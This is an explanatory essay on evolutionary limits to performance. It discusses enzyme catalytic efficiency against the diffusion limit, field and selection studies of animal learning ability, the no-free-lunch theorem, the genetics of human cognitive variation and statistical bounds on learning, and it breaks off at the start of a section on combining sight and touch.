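In 1976 Albery and Knowles worked out how the energy changes at each stage of TIM's reaction. According to *Uniform binding and negative catalysis at the origin of enzymes*, they also devised a mathematical function that measures how close an enzyme comes to converting its substrate as fast as diffusion delivers it. TIM came so close that biochemists still call it a perfect enzyme. *The Role of Protein Side Chains in Enzyme-Activating Conformational Changes* notes that TIM's active site is almost the same in species as different as yeast and chickens, although most of the rest of the protein has changed. This suggests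 that TIM was already nearly perfect as long as two billion years ago.

*Neutron structures of Leishmania mexicana triosephosphate isomerase in complex with reaction-intermediate mimics* gives a measured efficiency of 8.9 × 10⁶ per molar per second for yeast TIM converting GAP into DHAP, which is at least ten times below the bound. This is mainly because about 95% of GAP in water has combined with a water molecule, and TIM can't use this form. Counting only the usable GAP raises the efficiency to about 2 × 10⁸.

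This figure is also for the reverse of the reaction cells need when they break down glucose. An enzyme speeds up a reaction in both directions without changing the final balance between the two compounds. At equilibrium, 96% of the mixture is DHAP, according to *The return of metabolism*. The two conversions must cancel at that point, so TIM's efficiency with DHAP must be 24 times lower than with GAP, or about 3.7 × 10⁵. No mutation could therefore bring both directions to the diffusion limit. Diffusion sets an upper bound for every enzyme, but the physical limit for a particular reaction can be much lower.

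### A survey of thousands of enzymes

Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues (2011), in *The moderately efficient enzyme*, collected published values of k_cat and K_M for several thousand enzymes. The typical enzyme had a turnover number of about 10 per second and an efficiency of about 10⁵ per molar per second, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times below the diffusion limit.

The survey's data can also test the first condition, that performance strongly affects reproduction. Selection should usually act more strongly on the enzymes of central metabolism than on those of secondary metabolism, which makes specialised products such as pigments and toxins. According to the database BioNumbers, the survey's median turnover number was 79 per second for the central enzymes that process carbohydrates and energy, and 2.5 per second for secondary enzymes.

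This is a 30-fold difference in turnover number, but catalytic efficiency differs only about sixfold. Lynch's chapter and *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* both describe secondary enzymes as about 30 times less efficient, a figure that is too high if efficiency means k_cat/K_M. The result supports the first condition, but even a sixfold improvement would leave a typical enzyme hundreds of times below the diffusion limit.

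Chemistry could explain part of the difference. BioNumbers lists a median turnover number of 33.5 per second for isomerases, which rearrange a single molecule, and 3.7 per second for ligases, which join two. If central metabolism contains more of the easier reactions, its enzymes would be faster even if selection on them were no stronger.

#### Newer data and measurement problems

Larger collections give broadly similar turnover numbers. *Predicting Enzyme Turnover Numbers and Enabling Rational Enzyme Evolution* describes a set of 33,396 values with a geometric mean of about 5 per second and an older set of 4,271 with a mean of about 10. The larger set includes thousands of artificial mutants, so its lower average is not a better estimate for natural enzymes. For a separate set of 764 yeast enzymes, *Improving the phenotype predictions of a yeast genome‐scale metabolic model* reports a median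 of 71 per second overall and 120 for carbohydrate and energy metabolism. These collections draw on much of the same literature, so they are not independent confirmations.

Many of the underlying measurements are hard to compare. According to *IECata*, most efficiency values in the two main databases come without the temperature or acidity of the experiment. When several values existed for one enzyme, *Robust enzyme discovery and engineering with deep learning using CataPro* kept the highest k_cat and the lowest K_M. If one experiment gives a k_cat of 10 per second and a K_M of 100 micromolar, and another gives 20 per second and 400 micromolar, the efficiencies are 100,000 and 50,000 per molar per second. This method would give 200,000, which neither experiment found.

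Enzyme rates measured in test tubes can also differ from those in cells. *Global characterization of in vivo enzyme catalytic rates* compared laboratory turnover numbers for *E. coli* enzymes with the highest rates estimated inside living bacteria, and found that they typically differed 3.5-fold. Errors of this size could obscure a sixfold difference between groups of enzymes, but they can't explain a gap of a thousandfold or more between the typical enzyme and the diffusion limit.

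### Comparing enzymes that catalyse the same reaction

Researchers can reduce the effect of chemical differences between reactions by comparing enzymes that catalyze the same reaction. Usmanova, Plata and Vitkup (2024), in *Functional Optimization in Distinct Tissues and Conditions*, divided each enzyme's turnover number by the highest known for the same reaction in any species. They then asked whether cells that make many copies of an enzyme tend to have a version closer to that maximum.

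Selection for efficiency should be stronger on abundant enzymes, because improving them saves the cell more protein. If an enzyme makes up 1% of a cell's protein, a version that works 10% better lets the cell do the same work with about 0.1% less protein. For an enzyme that makes up a millionth of the protein, the same improvement saves only about a ten-millionth.

The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean that two rankings match exactly and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

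| Species | Enzymes | Relative turnover number and abundance | Relative turnover number and rate of protein evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70 | 0.52 | −0.55 |
| Thale cress (*Arabidopsis*) | 42 | 0.45 | −0.63 |
| *E. coli* | 24 | 0.46 | −0.50 |

More abundant enzymes tended to perform closer to the best level known. The better enzymes also evolved more slowly, as expected if selection removes mutations that would make them worse. However, Lynch's chapter reports no correlation between abundance and unadjusted turnover numbers. Differences in chemistry may have hidden the pattern.

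This is probably the best evidence from enzymes for the first condition, but the samples are small, and a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in rank. For humans and thale cress, Usmanova and colleagues measured abundance in the tissue where it best predicted the rate of protein evolution, a choice that may have made the correlations look stronger. Even the best enzyme known for a reaction may be far from the physical limit.

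### What drift can and cannot explain

Lynch's chapter attributes enzymes' moderate efficiency to the drift barrier, which implies that species with larger effective population sizes (Ne) should have better enzymes. Bar-Even and colleagues found that enzymes from prokaryotes were better than those from eukaryotes, but only slightly. The simplest model of a metabolic pathway predicts an enormous difference, because the activity at which selection becomes too weak to improve an enzyme further is proportional to Ne. The chapter suggests that the mix of species and experimental conditions in the data may have hidden a larger difference.

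A further difficulty for this explanation is that a cell could save protein by making fewer copies of a faster enzyme, even when the pathway gains nothing from the extra speed. If fitness falls in proportion to wasted protein, a 10% improvement in an enzyme that makes up a millionth of the protein in *E. coli* raises fitness by about 10⁻⁷, or 40 times the drift threshold. In humans, the enzyme would have to make up about 0.05% of the protein for the same improvement to reach the threshold. Drift could therefore explain many mediocre human enzymes, but it is a poor explanation for those in *E. coli*, where the typical turnover number is also about 10 per second. In the chapter, Lynch acknowledges the problem and calls low enzyme efficiency one of the big unsolved mysteries of evolutionary biochemistry.

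*Resource Uptake and the Evolution of Moderately Efficient Enzymes* (Labourel and Rajon, 2021) modelled how cells take in and process a nutrient. Selection strongly favoured better enzymes up to a point, after which fitness hardly changed. With even a slight excess of harmful mutations, simulated populations stayed within a narrow range of efficiency instead of drifting across this plateau. Labourel and Rajon concluded that real enzymes vary so much because they face different fitness landscapes, which depend on factors such as how fast the nutrient enters the cell and whether the reaction is easily reversed.

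TIM's neighbours in the glucose pathway are far from the diffusion limit, although the enzyme before TIM handles as many molecules as TIM does and the one after it handles twice as many. The importance of the pathway therefore can't explain why TIM is so much better. Reversibility might explain it, because TIM works close to equilibrium, where reverse conversions undo most of its work. If TIM makes 100 molecules of GAP while turning 90 back, the cell gains only 10, so it needs a lot of TIM activity to keep the pathway supplied.

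An enzyme's position in its pathway gives another test. The theory in Lynch's chapter predicts that early enzymes control the flow through a pathway more than late ones, so selection should refine them further. But *Optimality principles reveal a complex interplay of intermediate toxicity and kinetic efficiency* found that, among 266 *E. coli* enzymes, those at the ends of pathways were about eight times as efficient as those at the beginning. The paper attributes this to the need to control the final product precisely. The strength of selection may still matter, but an enzyme's position is evidently a poor way to estimate it.

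### What the other three conditions predict

Which enzyme property selection favors depends on how much substrate is available. When substrate is scarce, an enzyme benefits from a higher catalytic efficiency (k_cat/K_M), but when it is plentiful, the enzyme benefits mainly from a higher k_cat. In growing *E. coli*, about 60% of the measured substrates were present at more than ten times the K_M of their enzymes, according to Lynch's chapter. At ten times K_M, halving K_M would double the catalytic efficiency but make the reaction only 5% faster. For these enzymes, being far from the diffusion limit is therefore weak evidence that selection has failed.

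Turnover number would be a fairer measure for these enzymes, but the typical enzyme falls far short of the upper bound on that measure too. Lynch's chapter puts the bound for metabolic reactions at roughly 10⁶ per second, about 100,000 times the typical value. This bound is less certain than the diffusion limit because it depends on the chemistry of the reaction.

There is only weak evidence that conflicting objectives generally hold turnover numbers down, though they seem to in Rubisco. A faster enzyme might, for example, be less stable or act on the wrong molecules. But Labourel and Rajon note that k_cat explains only about 9% of the variation in K_M in the 2011 survey, and *How far can you go?* attributes the popular idea of a trade-off between activity and heat stability to inadequate sampling of possible proteins.

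The third condition, about noise and materials, does little to explain why enzymes differ. All enzymes consist mainly of the same 20 amino acids, and TIM shows that these are good enough to reach the diffusion limit for at least one reaction. They may not be good enough for harder reactions, but the surveys can't show this because nobody knows what the best possible enzyme would be for most of those reactions.

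The surveys also don't show whether small steps lead to a better enzyme. Evolution sometimes finds one quickly, as when soil bacteria evolved an enzyme that breaks down the pesticide paraoxon at close to the diffusion limit within a few decades of the pesticide's introduction. In the laboratory, attempts to improve an enzyme often give strongly diminishing returns and then no further improvement. *Enzyme engineering* points out that researchers then can't tell whether they have reached the best possible enzyme or a dead end. The same is true of a natural enzyme that has stopped improving.

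### Too many explanations

With four conditions to choose from, biologists can explain almost any enzyme after the fact. They can attribute a slow enzyme in a minor pathway to weak selection, and one in a major pathway to conflicting tasks or to a better version being out of reach. Gould and Lewontin objected to this kind of reasoning in their 1979 paper on the spandrels of St Mark's, complaining that when one adaptive story failed, biologists tried another. They called the habit the "Panglossian paradigm", after the professor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that this is the best of all possible worlds.

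Bialek replies that Gould and Lewontin's paper on spandrels contains no equations and almost no numbers, and that calculation separates a theory of optimal design from a story. We can predict much more about the spandrels' shape from the need to hold up the dome than from the need to display the artists' scenes, because many shapes would have displayed the scenes well but only a few would have held up the dome. For this reason, his standard of proof requires a hard problem and a measurement of how far the trait is from its physical limit.

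Enzymes solve a hard problem. They typically speed up reactions by a factor of 10⁷ to 10¹⁹, according to Lynch's chapter. Their distance from the diffusion limit can also be measured, and most enzymes convert their substrates more slowly than diffusion would allow.

To meet the same standard, the four conditions would have to predict which enzymes come closest to their limits. Researchers would need to estimate how strongly each enzyme affects fitness, how many tasks it has and how good its chemistry could be, all before looking at its speed. Usmanova and colleagues did something like this for the first condition, because researchers can count a cell's supply of an enzyme without knowing how well the enzyme works. Comparable estimates for the other three would be much harder to get. Dykhuizen and colleagues spent years on a single pathway to measure how a change in one enzyme affects growth,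 and researchers still disagree about the best possible speed of even a well-studied enzyme such as Rubisco.

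## How natural selection has acted on learning ability

Biochemists can compare an enzyme with the diffusion limit, but nobody has measured how close any animal comes to a physical limit on learning. Biologists can still ask whether learning meets the first two conditions for reaching such a limit. They have tracked good and poor learners in the wild to see which live longer and have more offspring, and bred laboratory animals for better learning to see what else changes.

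### General learning ability and what tests measure

General learning ability is the capacity to improve from experience at many kinds of task, including tasks that did not exist for most of a species' evolution. People use it to learn reading, driving and chess.

Learning efficiency is how much skill an individual gains from a given amount of experience, and it differs from skill level, memory and brain size. A chess master may have improved slowly over decades, while a beginner who gains more skill from each game still plays badly. Memory is only one part of learning. The Clark's nutcracker hides over 30,000 seeds for the winter and finds most of them months later, according to Thornton and Boogert in *Animal Cognition*, but a bird with such a memory for places may be slow to work out a new kind of puzzle. Two brains of the same size may also learn at different speeds.

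Test scores also depend on health, practice and willingness to take part. Average scores on human intelligence tests rose by about three points per decade during much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to be the main cause.

Researchers often look for a general factor, a single score that reflects the tendency of individuals who do well on one task to do well on others. In *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note that such a factor explains about 40% of the variation in human performance. They found one that explained 59.5% among 38 southern pied babblers, an African songbird. However, they used only three tasks, so the strongest factor would have explained at least a third of the variation even if the tasks had nothing in common. The only significant correlation was between two similar tasks, learning which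 lid hid a mealworm and then learning that the other lid now did.

The evidence for a general factor in other species is mixed. In pheasants, *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* describes a factor for learning speed, but every task involved choosing between colours. A "general" score in an animal study may therefore measure something much narrower than general learning ability. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* reports a general factor in Australian magpies across four more varied tasks. Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, found none in mouse lemurs.

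### Learning and survival in the wild

Mountain chickadees hide tens of thousands of food items in autumn and depend on them in winter. Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees*, tested 227 wild birds with groups of eight feeders that read a tag on each bird's leg. Only one of the eight opened for each bird, and the researchers counted how many wrong feeders the bird visited before the right one. In their fitted model, one more error per trial over the first 20 trials is associated with a lifespan about a third shorter. The model predicts an average lifespan of 3.1 years for the best spatial learners and 1.2 years for the worst.

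Poor health, which could make a bird both forgetful and short-lived, probably does not explain why good learners lived longer. The researchers also moved each bird's reward to another feeder and measured how quickly the bird adjusted. Illness should have impaired performance on this reversal task too, but that performance did not predict lifespan. Extra food during the test does not explain the good learners' longer lives either, since every trial ended with a seed.

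If better spatial learning does cause longer life, selection on it is far stronger than drift. A bird that made 0.01 fewer errors per trial would live about 0.4% longer. Even if only a tenth of this gain turned into extra offspring, the advantage would be 0.0004, which is eight times the drift threshold in a population with an Ne of 10,000. However, this selection acts on a specialised ability, and reversal learning, which biologists often use as a measure of flexibility, made no detectable difference to lifespan.

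Pheasants that adapted faster when a learned rule was reversed were more likely to die after release. Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *The quick are the dead*, trained chicks to find mealworms by location or colour, reversed the rule, and later released the birds on a farm. Of 154 birds, 76 were alive 60 days after release, and these survivors had been about 30% slower at reversal learning than the birds that died. In the fitted model, a chick whose accuracy improved by 10 percentage points more during the reversal had about 20% lower odds of survival.

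This result is less certain than the one for chickadees. The effect was similar in both years of the study but significant in only one of them on its own. The researchers measured improvement between a chick's first 15 choices and its last 15, so a chick that switched within its first few choices could have scored as slow. The farm also had feeders full of grain, and the researchers suggest that a bird that stuck to one reliable feeder may have met fewer predators, and that flexibility might be less of a disadvantage elsewhere.

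Studies of breeding success also disagree. Among 19 breeding babblers, Soravia and colleagues found that birds with a general score one standard deviation higher produced about 16% fewer fledglings per year, though the score did not predict how many young reached independence. *Does trappability and self-selection influence cognitive performance?* reports the opposite pattern in female magpies, with higher-scoring females fledging more young per year and having more survive to independence. Thornton and Boogert describe a link between spatial memory and breeding success in male New Zealand robins but not in females.

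The two mammal studies with the largest samples differ on whether general or specific cognitive abilities are linked to survival. Fichtel and colleagues found that, among 147 mouse lemurs, those with higher average scores across several tasks lived longer. More exploratory lemurs also lived longer, although they scored worse, so there may be two routes to a long life. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay studied 143 striped mice and linked survival to specific abilities such as problem-solving and self-control, but not to a composite measure of intelligence (*Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, 2023).

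#### What 211 comparisons add up to

*How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of 26 species, which contained 211 comparisons between a cognitive measure and survival, reproduction or a proxy for either.

| Result | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|
| No significant relationship | 149 |
| Better performers did better | 48 |
| Worse performers did better | 14 |

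Chance alone would produce about 11 significant results in 211 tests, so the 62 observed are probably not all flukes. But significant results were less common in larger samples, which suggests that studies with positive findings were more likely to be published. Nearly 70% of the significant results also held only under restrictions, such as for one sex or age group.

A study that finds "no significant relationship" may still have missed selection strong enough to matter in evolution. With 40 animals, a correlation must exceed about 0.31 to be significant, but an advantage of about one part in 20,000 is enough for selection to overcome drift when the effective population size is 10,000. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* adds that most studies last only two or three years and can miss rare but important events. In social species, a few skilled individuals can also make decisions that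 benefit many others, which reduces the fitness differences between good and poor learners.

In *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition*, Healy (2025) argues that there is still no compelling evidence that better cognition increases reproductive success, as distinct from survival. Body size and condition contribute more to breeding success and make the effect of cognition hard to isolate. On present evidence, selection on particular kinds of learning can be strong, but the effect of general learning ability on reproduction is indirect and varies with circumstances.

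### Breeding flies for better learning

In 2002 Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki reported an experiment that selected for learning in fruit flies. They let the flies lay eggs on two fruit-flavoured media, one of which contained bitter quinine. A few hours later they offered both media without quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs then laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They changed which flavour was bitter from generation to generation, so an inborn preference for one flavour did not help.

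From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies clearly avoided the medium that had been bitter. They had evolved faster learning and better memory, and the improvement carried over to new flavours. As with the oil content of maize, the original population evidently had the genetic variation needed to do better. Nepoux, Babin and colleagues (2015) also found substantial heritable variation in learning among twelve inbred lines from a natural population, in *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster*. A lack of useful mutations therefore can't explain why wild flies don't learn better than they do.

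Mery and Kawecki found a likely reason in 2003. When food was scarce, larvae from the selected populations competed less well than larvae from unselected ones. Crossing the selected populations with one another did not remove this disadvantage, so inbreeding did not cause it. The larvae had this disadvantage even though the test did not require them to learn anything.

Kawecki's group reported in 2008 that flies selected for learning ability died 15% sooner on average than unselected flies. The group also found that young adults from other populations, which had evolved longer lives under selection, learned almost 40% less well. Because the trade-off appears in both directions, it is unlikely to result from genes that spread by chance in one set of populations. But wild fruit flies rarely reach old age, so the reduced ability to compete as larvae probably matters more to their fitness than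 the shorter life.

Using an ability can also harm an animal. In 2005, Mery and Kawecki showed that flies trained to form long-term memories became more vulnerable to extreme dryness. Flies trained to form a less stable type of memory, which requires no new protein, showed no such effect.

Studies of other species suggest that the disadvantage is not always large. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps that became fast learners within ten generations of selection. The researchers compared their lifespan, fat reserves, body size and egg production with those of unselected wasps and found only modest trade-offs and no change in brain size. Madden and colleagues write in their pheasant paper that, in worms selected for learning smells, males survived less well but fathered more offspring.

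If faster learning harms wasps as little as it seems to, wild wasps could be slow learners because learning faster brings them little benefit. Faster learning might also harm them in a way that appears only in the wild, just as extra resistance to infection harms flies when food is short.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

Breeding for brain size tests learning less directly, because it assumes that a larger brain learns better. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, using guppies. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* describes the design. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so the researchers let each pair breed first. They chose the offspring of parents whose brains were especially large or small for their body size, and kept three lines of each type.

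The large-brained and small-brained lines of fish differed in relative brain size by 9% after two generations, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, and by 13.6% in the fourth generation, according to *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size*. Kotrschal's group reported in 2013 that large-brained females did better in a learning task involving numbers of symbols. Large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring.

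The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that the test had shown better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). Temperament is one possible complication. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues linked larger brains to a more proactive personality in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* (2014), and a bolder fish might do well in a test without learning faster.

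In a 2018 experiment, large-brained females learned to tell two colours apart no faster than small-brained ones, but adjusted better when the researchers reversed the rewarded colour. Boldness alone does not easily explain this result, because it should have helped with both parts of the test. The result also suggests that larger brains improved some kinds of learning and not others. However, the follow-up studies used the same selected lines, so they are not independent replications of the original experiment.

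*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that in artificial streams with a predatory fish, large-brained female guppies survived about 13.5% better than small-brained ones, but large-brained males had no such advantage. In tanks without predators, large-brained guppies of both sexes had 22% shorter lifespans than small-brained ones. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* found that males with larger brains also had more developed sexual traits, so not every other trait suffered. The best brain size for a guppy therefore probably depends on its sex and on how many predators live nearby.

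### When learning beats inborn behaviour

An animal that already knows what to do avoids the delay and mistakes of learning. In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens argued that learning is most useful when conditions differ between generations but stay fairly steady within a lifetime. If conditions stay the same from one generation to the next, selection can build the right response into the animal, and if they change at every moment, past experience is useless.

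Suppose that only one of two foods is nutritious in each generation, and that chance determines which. An inborn preference is right half the time. A learner guesses at its first meal and is right from then on, so on average it is right at 75% of its meals if it eats twice, but at 99.5% if it eats 100 times. Other things being equal, long-lived animals therefore gain more from learning.

In 2009 Aimee Dunlap and Stephens tested a version of the theory. Let F be the share of generations in which the usual best action is still best, and R the chance that an individual's experience points to the best action. An inborn rule succeeds with probability F, and an animal that follows its experience succeeds with probability R. If a correct choice is worth the same in every case and learning costs k in the same units, learning wins when

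R − F > k

| Environment | F | R | What does better if k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action nearly fixed, experience reliable | 0.95 | 0.90 | Inborn behaviour |
| Best action unpredictable, experience reliable | 0.50 | 0.90 | Learning |
| Best action unpredictable, experience useless | 0.50 | 0.50 | Inborn behaviour |

Dunlap and Stephens varied both quantities in populations of fruit flies for 30 generations. Some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it, as the theory predicts. A changing environment therefore does not always favour learning, because change that happens too quickly makes experience less useful.

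Selection can also adjust which associations an animal learns easily. *Origins of Knowledge* recounts classic experiments in which rats readily connected tastes with sickness, and sights and sounds with electric shocks. In a later experiment, Dunlap and Stephens paired quinine with colours or smells over 40 generations of flies and varied how reliable each pairing was. When only smell was a reliable signal, the flies became better at learning about smells and worse at learning about colours.

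Selection can't directly favour success at a task that has never occurred, so general learning ability can evolve only through its effects on tasks that did occur. If those tasks were few and familiar, as they were for Dunlap and Stephens's flies, selection would favour specialised learning. If they were varied and unpredictable, the mechanism that handled them best could have been one that also worked on new tasks.

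The tasks that learning serves do not always conflict. Better learning might help an animal find food, avoid predators and choose mates all at once, in which case the benefits would add up. But some tasks do conflict. Madden and colleagues note that male prairie voles with signs of poor spatial memory wander, meet more females and father more young. Learning also competes with other uses of the animal's resources, as the fly larvae show. The second condition therefore fails for at least some animals, though the size of the conflict varies.

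### What the no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out

There is also a mathematical argument, based on the no-free-lunch theorem, that no general learner can be good at everything. David Wolpert published the theorem in a general form in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states that, for problems with two possible answers, every learning method averages exactly 50% accuracy over all possible problems when tested only on cases it has not seen.

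If an animal meets four kinds of berry, each either safe or poisonous, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible worlds. After it has tried three kinds, two of these worlds still fit its experience, one in which the fourth kind is safe and one in which it is poisonous. If all 16 worlds are equally likely, any method of guessing whether the fourth kind is safe will be right half the time, whatever the first three were like.

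The no-free-lunch result depends on counting all possible worlds equally. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that under this assumption, past cases are no evidence about new ones. The assumption also gives nearly all the weight to worlds without any pattern. For example, a list labeling 1,000 kinds of berry as safe or poisonous takes 1,000 bits to write out. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one list in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, has a description that short. Real environments do have patterns. Similar plants often contain similar poisons, and what was true yesterday is usually true today.

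The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* cites theoretical work showing that a preference for simple explanations is enough to learn from data of low complexity. A single learning method can therefore do well on a very wide range of structured problems, even though it does no better than chance on average across all conceivable problems.

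Inborn assumptions still matter when experience is scarce. Suppose one of 1,024 possible rules correctly describes which berries are safe, and each clue eliminates half of the remaining rules. A learner that starts with no preference needs 10 clues to find the correct rule. One born assuming that the answer is among four particular rules needs only two, but it never finds the correct rule if that assumption is wrong.

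A learner could compromise between them by giving those four rules half of its initial confidence and spreading the other half over the remaining 1,020. It would then need about three clues if one of the four was right and about 11 if not, only one more than the better method in each case. This calculation leaves out the time and energy needed to keep track of so many rules, which could matter a great deal to an animal. The theorem leaves them out too, so it can't show that evolution had to choose between general and specialised learning, or how close an evolved learner comes to its limit.

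### Heritable differences among people

Part of the variation in people's cognitive test scores is genetic. Heritability, the share of variation within a particular population that is associated with genetic differences, rose from 41% at age 9 to 66% at age 17 in a 2010 study of about 11,000 pairs of twins. It does not explain differences between groups, and a highly heritable trait can still respond to schooling or nutrition.

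Very many genes influence intelligence test scores. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues analysed data from about 270,000 people and found 205 regions of the genome associated with these scores. A genetic score combining common variants from across the genome predicted only about 5% of the variation in test scores in other samples. Some of these associations also reflect family background, since parents shape their children's surroundings as well as passing on genes.

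If higher ability increased fitness, selection should have removed the variants that lower it. One reason they persist is that mutation keeps producing new ones. Suppose each person receives U new harmful mutations that affect the brain, and each mutation lowers fitness by a fraction s. Selection removes a fraction s of the existing mutations per generation, so their average number per person, n, settles where gains equal losses:

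U = s × n, which gives n = U/s

With U = 0.5 and s = 0.005 (invented values), the average person carries 100 such mutations. The number varies between people with a standard deviation of √100, or 10, so nobody is free of them. If each mutation lowered a test score by one point, these mutations alone would give scores a standard deviation of 10 points. That would account for 44% of the variance on a scale with the usual standard deviation of 15. Someone with 80 of these mutations would score 20 points above the average.

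Three kinds of evidence fit this account. In a 2018 study of about 20,000 people in Scottish families, David Hill and colleagues attributed more than half of the genetic variation in intelligence to variants that standard surveys of common variants miss, many of them probably rare. Harmful mutations should be rare, because selection removes them before they spread. Researchers later examined the genes of nearly 500,000 British adults and found eight in which rare damaging variants had large effects on cognitive function. In a 2015 study of more than 350,000 people, those whose parents were more closely related tended to have lower cognitive scores, as expected if many harmful variants do most of their damage when a child inherits two copies.

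The balance between mutation and selection can't explain the common variants as easily. At a single DNA site that mutates once in 100 million generations, a harmful variant settles at a frequency of 10⁻⁸/s. To reach 30%, it would need an s of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is less than a thousandth of the drift threshold for humans. Unless such a variant also had some benefit, chance must have controlled its frequency.

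Trade-offs are the other main explanation, but they do not preserve variation by themselves. If one compromise were best for everyone, selection would favour it and remove the alternatives. Variation lasts when the best compromise differs between places, times or sexes. Thornton and Boogert describe a proposal of this kind for mountain chickadees. Hidden food is vital to the birds at high altitudes, and movement between high and low altitudes could maintain differences in spatial memory.

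In humans, the evidence for such trade-offs is mixed. Savage and colleagues found that variants associated with higher test scores tended to go with longer life and a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease, but also a higher risk of autism. Selection can also favour lower test performance. In Iceland, variants associated with more education became slightly rarer among people born between 1910 and 1990, because carriers had fewer children. We can infer little from this about earlier human evolution, since contraception and long schooling are recent.

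Whichever explanation is right, the variation suggests that the typical person has not reached a limit on cognitive performance. Some people perform better with the same kinds of cells and much the same body plan, just as a tobacco Rubisco with one changed amino acid outperforms the ordinary enzyme. Their advantage may have drawbacks, so the typical person could still be close to a fitness maximum.

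The size of the remaining gap is much harder to judge. In the example above, simple addition would put a person with none of the 100 mutations 100 points above average, but the effects of so many changes need not add up, and returns could diminish as they do when a single enzyme improves. Intelligence scores also only rank people relative to one another. A person who scores 130 does not learn 30% faster than one who scores 100, and the scores alone are not enough to calculate the distance to a physical limit.

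## What limits learning, and how close evolution could have come

To judge how far a learner is from its limit, researchers need a task with a known best performance. Three bounds can determine what that is:

- The statistical bound is the best that any learner could do with the available evidence, even with unlimited time to think.
- The computational bound is the best it could do with that evidence and a limited number of steps of calculation.
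- The bodily bound is the best that a brain could do given its energy supply, signal speed, wiring, skull size and lifespan.

Someone testing whether a coin is fair faces the statistical bound, because thinking harder can't replace more tosses. Chess illustrates the computational bound, since the board shows everything relevant but nobody can work through every continuation. An animal's body contributes to both bounds by limiting how much the animal can experience and compute.

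### Telling a 60% chance from a 50% chance

Suppose an animal can feed at two places. One provides food on 60% of visits and the other on 50%, and the animal knows these rates but not which place is which. An ideal learner would weigh the evidence as follows:

1. Finding food at place A is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely if A is the better place. Finding none is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely.
2. Multiplying these factors over many visits gives the odds that A is better. Adding their logarithms is equivalent. If A really is better, each visit to A adds 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.020, on average. A visit to the other place is almost equally informative.
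3. An error rate of 5% requires odds of 19 to 1, and ln 19 is about 2.94.
4. Dividing 2.94 by 0.020 gives roughly 145 visits.

Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, give a general formula for problems like this:

number of trials ≈ (2σ² / Δ²) × ln(1/δ)

Here Δ is the gap between the two rates, σ² is the variance of a single outcome (about 0.245) and δ is the accepted chance of error. The formula gives about 150 trials, and halving the gap would quadruple that number.

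An animal that does not know the food rates needs many more visits, because it must also rule out that both places provide food about 55% of the time. That possibility is only half as far from the truth, so each visit provides about a quarter as much evidence against it. Kaufmann and colleagues proved a lower bound which implies that any method that keeps its error rate at 5%, whatever the food rates are, needs at least 420 visits on average.

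An animal that makes this comparison at two meals a day would need about seven months, longer than many small animals live. But it would lose little by never learning which place is better, because choosing at random gives food on 55% of visits, 92% as often as the better place does. Selection for learning such small differences may therefore be weak.

### How animals and people compare

Larger differences are much easier to learn. If one place provides food 90% of the time and the other 10%, two outcomes that point the same way give odds of 81 to 1 on which place is better. In *Mixed representations of choice direction and outcome by GABA/glutamate cotransmitting neurons*, mice chose between two ports whose reward rates switched after every 50 rewards. As the statistical bound suggests, the mice adjusted in fewer trials when the rates were 90% and 10% than when they were 80% and 20% or 70%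 and 30%.

These mice still fell short of the bound. With reward rates of 90% and 10% on the two sides, they earned a reward on 78% of trials. Simply changing sides after two failures in a row would have earned a reward on about 85%, and the best possible strategy would have done at least as well.

Rats came closer in a different task. *The rat approximates an ideal detector of changes in rates of reward* (Gallistel and colleagues, 2001) compared rats with a mathematical model that detects changes as quickly as the evidence allows. When reward rates changed often, the rats adjusted about as fast as the model. In 1978 John Krebs, Alejandro Kacelnik and Peter Taylor found that great tits choosing between two feeding places sampled both, then settled on one after roughly the number of trials that would bring them the most food.

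People can do badly on simple guessing tasks even when they have learned the odds well. When one of two lights comes on 70% of the time in a random order, people often guess that light on about 70% of trials. They are right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, whereas always guessing the more frequent light would make them right 70%. With long practice and good feedback, many people move towards the better strategy.

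Random errors in the brain's calculations also limit learning. In 2019 Charles Findling and colleagues studied people choosing between options whose payoffs kept changing. Most of the choices that seemed to go against a person's own estimates came from errors in updating those estimates rather than from deliberate exploration. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026) examined this variability by giving people the same problems twice. Overlooked features of the problems explained only about 14% of it, and most of the rest may have been truly random.

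### Combining sight and touch

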